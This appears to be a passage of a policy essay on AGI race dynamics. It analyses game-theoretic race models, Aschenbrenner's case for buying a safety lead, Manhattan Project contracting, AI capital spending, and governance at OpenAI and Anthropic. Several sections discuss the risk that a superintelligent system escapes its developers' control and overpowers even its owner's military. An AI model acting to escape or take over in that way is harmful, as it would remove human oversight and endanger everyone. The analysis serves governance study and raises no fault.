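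According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible in principle. One reader objected that winning could be worth much more to an individual who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing, which would raise the threshold. This objection may apply better to a company head than to a government.

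Trust is not easy even above the threshold. If the chance of doom is 20% and doom is still nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should refrain only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too, which is four times the confidence needed in Katzke and Futerman's table.

### Do the reasons for racing undercut it?

Katzke and Futerman also claim that the assumptions behind a race are what make it so dangerous. The case for an American sprint assumes that superintelligence would give the first state a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and put their survival first. If we grant both, they see three dangers:

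- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. They might hold back if they didn't know about the project or understand its importance, or if they expected to win themselves. But the project would be too big to hide, rivals who saw no importance in superintelligence would not be racing, and rivals who expected to win would be too close for the United States to have time for safety.
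- A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
- The few people in charge of the winning system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

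The argument is strongest on how bad a loss of control would be. A system that can defeat every other army can presumably defeat its owner's army as well. The argument is weaker on how likely a loss of control is. A sudden jump makes control harder than slow progress would, but that doesn't establish how hard control is in either case, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability. Someone who puts the probability at one in a thousand could accept everything they say about speed and still want to race.

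The danger of an attack depends on leaders believing in superintelligence strongly enough to risk a war over it. They may believe in it enough to fund a race but not enough to fight over it, in which case they could race without attacking each other.

The assumption that governments care only about survival is also questionable, because it implies that winning gives a country nothing that mutual restraint would not. Yet Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that wants dominance as well as safety might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma unless it thought the danger was large.

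They also give an example in which a state would rationally race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, because the chance of the worst outcome is 10% if it builds and 20% if it holds back. An agreement would have to make it more than 90% confident in Chinese restraint to change its decision, whereas their table required only 11%. The trust dilemma may well be the right game, but depending on the payoffs, the trust it requires could be modest or nearly impossible to achieve.

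### The prisoner's dilemma at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, applies it to two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

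Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize. If that is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. For illustration, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone adds 2:

| What happens | One country's payoff if c = 1 | One country's payoff if c = 3 |
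|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

The prize is the same in both columns, but a country gains by defecting when the danger is small (7 instead of 6) and loses when the danger is larger (5 instead of 6). So despite the paper's title, the model doesn't show that the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on how the two governments compare the prize with the danger. The model assumes that they see the prize and the danger in the same way, which is unlikely.

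In both columns, a country should accelerate if its rival does, because the model uses the same c whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, and it is an important one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close follower makes the leader less careful, so joining a race adds to the danger. Suppose that in the right-hand column c doubled to 6 when both countries accelerated. If its rival accelerated, a country would then get 0 from accelerating too and 1 from staying out, so it should stay out.

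Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries get some benefit from AI until it does. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off and careful development brings larger benefits in the meantime. In the left-hand column, if there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive this round, the payoff from careful work needs to be only about 0.11 higher per round than the payoff from breaking ranks. If the chance is 50%, it needs to be 1 higher. An agreement would therefore be harder to keep as AGI came closer, when people would be most likely to want one.

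A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

### Changing the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise it in three steps. They say that only the order of the numbers matters. These are the payoffs to one country:

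| What happens | Advocates' view | After counting the risks | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding cooperation and deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the risks makes mutual racing worse, but a country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A decisive advantage is also doubtful, however. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and they could prevent that by stealing its model's weights or attacking its data centres. These doubts lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, so racing is no longer always better and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

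Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached their conclusion more easily, because they count the risk of losing control only when both countries race, although a country racing alone could lose control too. The last column, however, favors their argument. They value mutual restraint at 5 partly because of the benefits of cooperation, but governments would still have to agree to cooperate.

They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a rival is less likely to if the country itself doesn't. This is plausible for China at present, but their answer would be weaker if the Chinese government committed to racing.

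### Three ways to lose

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, placed AGI more clearly in the history of arms races. They describe two old risks, that a rival may overtake you and that the race may start a war, and a new one, that you may lose control of what you are racing to build.

The first is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. On war, they expect a race to speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A government might also be quicker to fire if it feared, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find and destroy its nuclear forces.

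They are less sure about a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and one nuclear power seems unlikely to bomb another's data centres over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a rival whose AI was visibly improving itself might cause similar alarm. Their first two risks can also trade off against the third. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to fight over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

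A race could make a loss of control more likely because it takes time and people away from alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to work on safety together. When several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the 2013 model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1, meaning that they consider a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

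### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner knew about this danger in 2024 but drew the opposite conclusion. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety, for example by doing extra alignment work just as AI began to speed up its own development. The United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

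He thought a treaty without such a lead was fanciful, because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good. He expected any agreement in a tight race to be unstable because it would be too easy to break.

The formula s = Δ/e supports him. With enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. *Against racing to AGI* reports another argument for his view. Alignment researchers may need the most capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI development could also slow their work.

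But sprinting for a lead may also make the rival more hostile. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 while the lead doubles, safety stays at 0.4 and the chance of disaster stays at 60%. Also, only the lead over the nearest competitor matters. If OpenAI is a year ahead of every Chinese company but only weeks ahead of Anthropic, it can spend only weeks on safety unless the government makes both wait.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of this research consists of testing for dangerous abilities, which helps only if the developer can stop when a test finds them. After years of refusing to slow down, a country would have to do so just when its advantage looked greatest.

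Rendall and colleagues find the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan unclear. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. Then either China would have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to overthrow its government and disarm it with losses Washington was willing to accept. They add that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment, so it might not use a lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, and an American monopoly could produce a dictator in the United States.

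His doubts about treaties are harder to answer. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, but they admit that this could change if training needed much less computing power or could be spread over many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore hold only for a while, and so might a lead, especially if rivals can steal the model.

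In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than plan to win the race or restrict the pace of AI. It would do this partly by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' military AI. This could make coming second less damaging, and so reduce the pressure to cut corners. The strategy would do less to protect a country from a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

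## Who paid for the bomb, and who is paying for AGI?

In the Manhattan Project, companies designed, built and ran many of the plants, while the government paid for everything and kept the result. Models of a race leave out this division, because each competitor in them is a single player that does the work and collects the prize. Business is also doing much of the work on AGI, but on very different terms, so it is only half right to say that government built the bomb and business is building AGI.

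### DuPont's dollar

DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford, did not want the job. It had made explosives since 1802 and was used to designing and building its own factories, which is why Leslie Groves wanted it. According to *DuPont Company*, from the US Energy Department's office for scientific information (OSTI), Groves told the company's managers on 31 October 1942 that the outcome of the war might depend on them. They sent some of their best engineers to Chicago for a week to review the physicists' work. On 10 November they told Groves that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every assumption turned out well, but that the odds were poor.

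The chain reaction was far outside DuPont's experience, and the company was already short of technical staff. Its president, Walter Carpenter, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that the request was about the same as asking for perpetual motion. He also feared an accident that might devastate the area around the plant. And he remembered that after the First World War, critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" and accused it of stirring up war to sell gunpowder.

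Carpenter was therefore worried about losing too much and also about earning too much. Groves sent a letter of intent on 1 December, the day before Enrico Fermi's team achieved its chain reaction, and the contract that followed dealt with both worries. It was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, in which the state repays all the contractor's costs and adds a set fee. Because the parties fix the fee in advance, the contractor cannot earn more by spending more. DuPont's terms were these:

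- The government paid all costs, including the salaries of the DuPont staff it borrowed.
- The fee was one dollar, and any other profit went back to the government.
- The government got all patent rights.
- The government covered any losses or liabilities that DuPont might incur.

DuPont gave up profit and patents in return for protection from financial ruin and from accusations of profiteering. It also insisted on complete control of the work, which suited Groves. The Chicago physicists had to accept a subordinate role.

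This control turned out to matter. DuPont's engineers gave the first Hanford reactor 2,004 tubes for uranium, about 500 more than the physicists' design called for. When the reactor started up in September 1944, a by-product of fission began to suppress the chain reaction, and the operators overcame this by loading uranium into the spare tubes. A company that had to pay for its own reactor might have included fewer of them.

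DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement as early as September 1945. The secretary of war pleaded with Carpenter to stay, but the company left in 1946 and General Electric took over Hanford. In 1950 the government wanted new reactors for the hydrogen bomb programme, and DuPont agreed to build them only after asking for a letter from President Truman on their importance to national security. The fee was again one dollar. Time reported that DuPont had only just received the first one, because the government had taken so long to wind up the old contract. (The same government was pursuing three antitrust suits against the company.)

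DuPont could leave the bomb project in 1946 because it had invested none of its own money, whereas a frontier AI company that stopped pursuing AGI today would have to write off its main investment.

### From state monopoly to private reactors

DuPont's one-dollar fee was unusual, but its arrangement with the government was otherwise typical. At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran the electromagnetic one. Both companies took larger fees, but the government owned the plants. General Electric hoped to make a business of nuclear power, and when it agreed to run Hanford, the government also agreed to build it an atomic laboratory near its works in Schenectady, New York. So some contractors did expect to gain from atomic work, if only indirectly.

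The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made state ownership permanent. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned all fissile material and the plants that produced it in quantity. The Senate committee that drafted the law called this a "Government monopoly" and hoped to reconcile it with free enterprise by letting companies run the plants.

In the mid-1960s, AEC commissioner Ramey wrote in *Economy in Government Contracting* that about 135,000 people worked directly in the atomic programme and only about 7,000 of them were AEC employees. The AEC decided what its contractors should do and left them to decide how. Ramey compared this to the relationship between a board of directors and a manager.

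In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and operate nuclear reactors under licence, although the government owned the fuel for another ten years. Electricity companies then ran into Carpenter's problem, since a bad accident could cost more than any insurer would cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by capping liability at $560 million per accident. Private insurers would cover the first $60 million of damage and the government up to $500 million more. Beyond that, nobody owed the victims anything unless Congress chose to help.

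A nuclear power company after 1957 is a closer parallel to a frontier AI company than DuPont is. It owned its reactor, sold electricity to the public and hoped to make money. But it needed a licence to operate, and its customers never used the reactor itself, whereas a frontier AI company's customers use the model directly.

### The difference in five questions

Google is a convenient example of a frontier company because it publishes its accounts.

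| | DuPont at Hanford, 1943 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the product? | The government | Google |
| Who bears the loss? | The government | Shareholders first, then lenders |
| Who chooses the customers? | The Army, the only customer | Google, within the law |
| Who sets the pace? | Groves | Google's managers, under pressure from rivals and investors |
| Who keeps the profit? | The government, if there is any | Google's shareholders |

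Two of these answers need qualifying. (How much say shareholders have over a company's pace depends partly on its voting rules, and how freely it can choose customers depends on what its government can forbid.)

An AI company can also cause losses beyond the money it invests. People harmed by its AI can sue, but the company can't pay out more than it has. In a large enough disaster the public would bear most of the loss, as it would have in 1943. But in 1943 the government had agreed to this in writing, and in 1957 Congress debated how much to promise. Frontier companies are building without a comparable agreement, so nobody has settled in advance how much of the risk the public should carry or what it should get in return.

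Groves did not entirely control the pace either. He wanted plutonium as soon as possible, but he had to rely on DuPont's engineers to tell him how soon that was. DuPont had no reason to promise an early date, since it had no rival and its fee was fixed at one dollar. Google's engineers may be just as honest about what is safe, but their managers know that OpenAI or Anthropic could release something better next month.

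### Two billion dollars, and seven hundred billion

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and the Hanford plant accounted for $350 million of that, according to Time. Trend Reader (2026) converts the total to roughly $30 billion in today's dollars, though adjusting by consumer prices gives somewhat more. American output averaged about $200 billion a year during the war, so the project used about 0.25% of it over four years, and around 0.4% in its most expensive year.

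*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on buildings and equipment. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost about every two weeks.

In February, an investment firm estimated such spending at $646 billion for the year, or about 2% of American output (Fortune, 2026). The companies' October plans come to about 2.3% by the same measure, nine times the Manhattan Project's average share. Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Some of the companies' spending is also outside the United States. But even half of the total would be well above the Manhattan Project's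 share in its most expensive year.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, more than the entire Manhattan Project. It projects that companies would complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. The total investment would be $10.3 trillion over eight years, or 3.63% of output a year, a larger share than the country spent on its canals, railways or highways. The projection is based on planned projects, which can be delayed. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

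The big technology companies used to pay for this out of what they earned. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle was about $97 billion in 2020 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026, for the first time more than the cash their operations bring in. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

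Lenders and outside investors are making up the difference. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports firmer figures from the Bank. The large cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

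An off-balance-sheet commitment is a promise to pay that a company does not record as debt. For example, Meta is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will rent them once they open, according to Fitzgerald. Other investors own the rest, but they are relying on Meta's rent.

Some of the financing is also circular, as when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thought the commitments could come under strain if investors came to expect less revenue from AI.

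The American government also borrowed heavily during the Second World War, but the Treasury would have repaid its lenders out of taxes even if every reactor at Hanford had failed. People who lend money for a data centre get it back only if somebody pays to use the data centre, or if a company like Meta can cover the rent from its other business.

### Why somebody has to buy it

If the four companies go on spending $730 billion a year, after six years they will need roughly $475 billion a year from AI sales just to cover the wear on their equipment, before they pay for buildings, electricity or staff. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the same share holds for all four companies, they will buy about $475 billion of equipment each year and must earn that back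 over the following six years, at about $79 billion a year. After six years they will have six years' purchases in use, which brings the total they must earn back to about $475 billion a year.

Hardly any government programme could provide that much revenue. The US government could pay for AI on this scale if it gave AI the priority it gave the Second World War, but nobody has proposed anything close to that. The money therefore has to come from businesses and very large numbers of ordinary users. Meta has told investors that Muse, its consumer AI agent, is very expensive to run and will be profitable after costs fall more than tenfold and revenue reaches a large scale. A few thousand government users could not bring in that much revenue.

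The companies also have to sell soon, because their chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. A company that holds back a finished model for a year of safety tests is paying for equipment that could have been earning money. Groves lost nothing by storing a finished bomb, because plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

Investors watch sales closely, and Google is under pressure to sell AI partly because AI threatens its search business. Chittum describes how Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion of its market value in a day in October 2026, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Growth in search had slowed, and investors feared that AI was taking customers from it. Microsoft's shares rose the same week after its cloud business grew 48%.

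A company could still sell ordinary AI and keep a more dangerous system in the laboratory. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. While that lasts, a company that delays one model can rent out its computers for other work, so the delay costs less than it might seem. But the companies' spending plans assume much larger revenue later. Amazon expects its cloud division to become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years, which may be hard to achieve while rivals sell more capable models.

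### Is political economy the real break?

Tooze made the strongest version of this contrast in the Financial Times in October 2026. He argued that political economy (who owns the technology, who finances it and who profits) separates AI from the Manhattan Project and from the Cold War of the film *Dr Strangelove*. In his account, the bomb had "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls", whereas AI runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

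People were making money from weapons that could end civilisation long before AI companies existed. Most of the people who made American nuclear weapons worked for contractors, among them Union Carbide, General Electric and DuPont. The companies that built the bombers and missiles to carry the weapons made ordinary profits, had shareholders, and lobbied for more orders. President Eisenhower was worried enough about them to warn the country against the "military-industrial complex" in 1961.

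But the companies that ran the plants had only one important customer, the government, which also owned the dangerous part of the business, including the reactors. In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the government would close four plutonium reactors and cut uranium enrichment by a quarter. The companies lost some work, but they had no reactors to write off and no lenders to repay. Tooze is right about this difference, which holds for the whole Cold War as well as for the years at Los Alamos.

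It is less clear that removing the profit motive made the work safer. Ramey thought it did, because a contractor that is repaid all its costs has "no incentive to cut corners on safety". The AEC was wary of contracts that rewarded savings, since companies might save money by neglecting maintenance. But Ramey was defending his own agency's system, and Hanford's record counts against his claim. The plant released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area and left millions of gallons of waste in leaking tanks, which the government is still cleaning up. Its managers had no profit to protect, but they had production targets to meet, and secrecy kept the neighbours from complaining.

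The AEC even encouraged competition. In 1953 it hoped for "healthy rivalry" between General Electric and DuPont in making plutonium, and Ramey later said such competition had lowered costs even without a profit motive. So a government AGI project would not need to find customers, but it could still face pressure to go fast.

Tooze also passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Alongside it he shares a post by Esteban Actis, who goes further and says that stopping the AI boom would bring down the American economy, so nobody has any incentive to slow down. The remark about the Manhattan Project is plainly true, but Actis is probably exaggerating.

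Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect. He found that building data centres had raised American output by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, brought the effect to about 0.6%. The model works in much the same way in reverse, so if the boom ended and the share gains were lost, output would drop by about as much, but faster, which would hurt the economy but be far from a collapse.

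Furman warns that this is only one model. It was also not designed to trace a chain of defaults from a data centre to its lenders and on to other borrowers, which is the risk the Bank of England fears. There is some evidence from November 2026, when Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week. Prices partly recovered, and Morningstar reports that the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets. The Bank added that a more severe shock could be different.

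The companies' shareholders and lenders therefore have more to lose from a pause than the economy as a whole. They have good reason to claim that their losses would be the economy's losses too, and a government that believed them would hesitate to slow AI down even if it thought the danger was real. The government could offer to cover the companies' losses during a pause, using the same kind of protection that persuaded a reluctant DuPont to start work in 1942. This would cost far more for AI companies that are eager to continue, because the government would be taking on some part of those $4 trillion in commitments.

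## Can shareholders push a company to build AGI faster than it thinks safe?

DuPont's shareholders stood to gain one dollar from the plutonium plant at Hanford. Shareholders in a frontier AI company have far more at stake, and critics of the industry tend to assume that these shareholders can push the company to build AGI faster.

Shareholders could sue directors who put safety before profit, or vote them out, but lawsuits and votes have little force. Pressure over money, staff and customers is a good deal stronger. Shareholders could refuse to put in more money when the company needed it, and employees who own shares could revolt or walk out. A careful company could also lose customers to a faster rival, which would hurt it even if its shareholders were patient.

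### What directors owe their shareholders

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and most large companies incorporate in Delaware. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must be loyal to it and its shareholders and take proper care over their decisions. These duties don't oblige them to make as much money as possible as soon as possible, though many people think they do. Under the business judgment rule, courts won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and without a conflict of interest. Directors who hold back a dangerous model can point to the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulations that a disaster would bring, all of which would cost shareholders money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, likewise says that American law gives ordinary boards considerable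 latitude to look beyond immediate profit.

This latitude has limits. In 2010 a Delaware court cancelled a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, had set up to preserve a culture in which profit mattered little. Directors who sell control of a company also generally have to get the best price they can. These rules might create legal problems for a company that announced it was giving up AGI for good, but they would hardly affect one that wanted to wait six months.

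OpenAI and Anthropic have even more room to resist shareholder pressure, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, states that its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

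This duty permits caution without requiring much of it. Directors could say they had balanced the three interests whether they released a model or delayed it. Only shareholders can sue them over the balance, and the technology firm SoftwareSeni gives the threshold as 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. Someone who fears the company's next model but owns less stock than that has to wait until it causes harm and then sue under ordinary liability law. The public benefit form therefore helps protect careful directors from impatient shareholders, but it gives the public less protection from careless directors.

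A public duty may also make money harder to raise. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public duty could lead some investors to pay less for its stock. If they did, the discount didn't stop Anthropic from setting a record.

### Who has the votes

Shareholders with no legal case could still replace the directors if they had enough votes. At the leading American companies they don't.

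| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary company |
| Who chooses the directors? | A non-profit foundation | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three | The founders, through shares with extra votes |
| What can outside shareholders decide alone? | Not who sits on the board | Almost nothing | Nothing the founders oppose |

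OpenAI has had its present structure since October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director, under an agreement with California's attorney general, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise the chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody he designates decides whether to release it, after advice from an internal group.

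The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to deal with this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote.

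Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, of which the public can buy one. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, however much stock they buy. Anthropic warns them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They would have a say if most of the founders couldn't agree, because the founders' share would then vote in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose their special vote once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

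Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One of the trust's five seats is empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that the employees, unlike the trustees, own stock.

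It seems unclear who at Anthropic would make the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, but Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving such decisions to the board.

The founders of Meta and Alphabet keep control more simply, through shares with ten votes each and no trust or foundation above the company. Bostrom notes that anyone can buy stock in either company, although a few people hold the controlling stakes. Mark Zuckerberg could therefore slow down or speed up Meta's AI work even if the other shareholders objected.

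Investors have not penalized founders much for keeping this control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

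The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' votes as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders. But each Anthropic founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but each would still have about 48 million shares and therefore a personal interest in the share price.

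### The money still to come

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81 billion and was the largest initial public offering on record. That is about 40 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, without adjusting for inflation. The buyers cannot use their shares to change who runs the company.

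Shareholders have already handed over their money, so their only remedy is to sell their shares. Investors who have yet to put money in have more power, because the company may need them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale. Some of the $81 billion from the sale went to existing shareholders who were selling, but even if all of it had gone to Anthropic, the company would have had $212 billion, just over a quarter of its computing commitments.

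The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would take about twelve years to bring in $800 billion, even if it spent none of that revenue on anything else. Anthropic therefore has to grow very quickly, or persuade investors that it will.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spent billions more than it earned. On either view, Anthropic has enough money to pause for some weeks, but falling a year behind would be much more serious.

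Customers react faster than investors do. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz considers this disappointing. He blames a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by one of OpenAI's. If a few months with somewhat weaker models can slow growth that much, a company that withheld its best model for a year would expect to lose a lot of business. The same would be true of a company without shareholders if it relied on sales to pay its bills.

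Mowshowitz finds the same pressure in Anthropic's plans. He reads the filing as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the most extreme form of this dangerous and wants a legal speed limit on it. His position may be consistent with the filing, which describes competition under present rules that he wants to change. But if Congress never changes them, then on Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic has told its investors that it will have to pursue recursive self-improvement to compete.

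### OpenAI's four days in November

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote in choosing its directors. Four days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Stokel-Walker attributes the reversal to a staff revolt and pressure from investors, which reinforced each other. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure had put that deal in doubt. Nobody knows how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, out of anger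 at a board that explained itself badly, or for the money. Whatever their reasons, nearly all of them were ready to leave, and the board risked being left in control of a company with almost no staff.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, according to Stokel-Walker. Although people often describe the episode as investors defeating a board that was worried about safety, it does not prove that investors would override a warning about a dangerous model. A board that had named a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side.

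It did show that a board's legal powers give it little control when the staff can all leave for the same employer. The Army never had this problem at Los Alamos, because no rival laboratory was ready to hire the whole staff.

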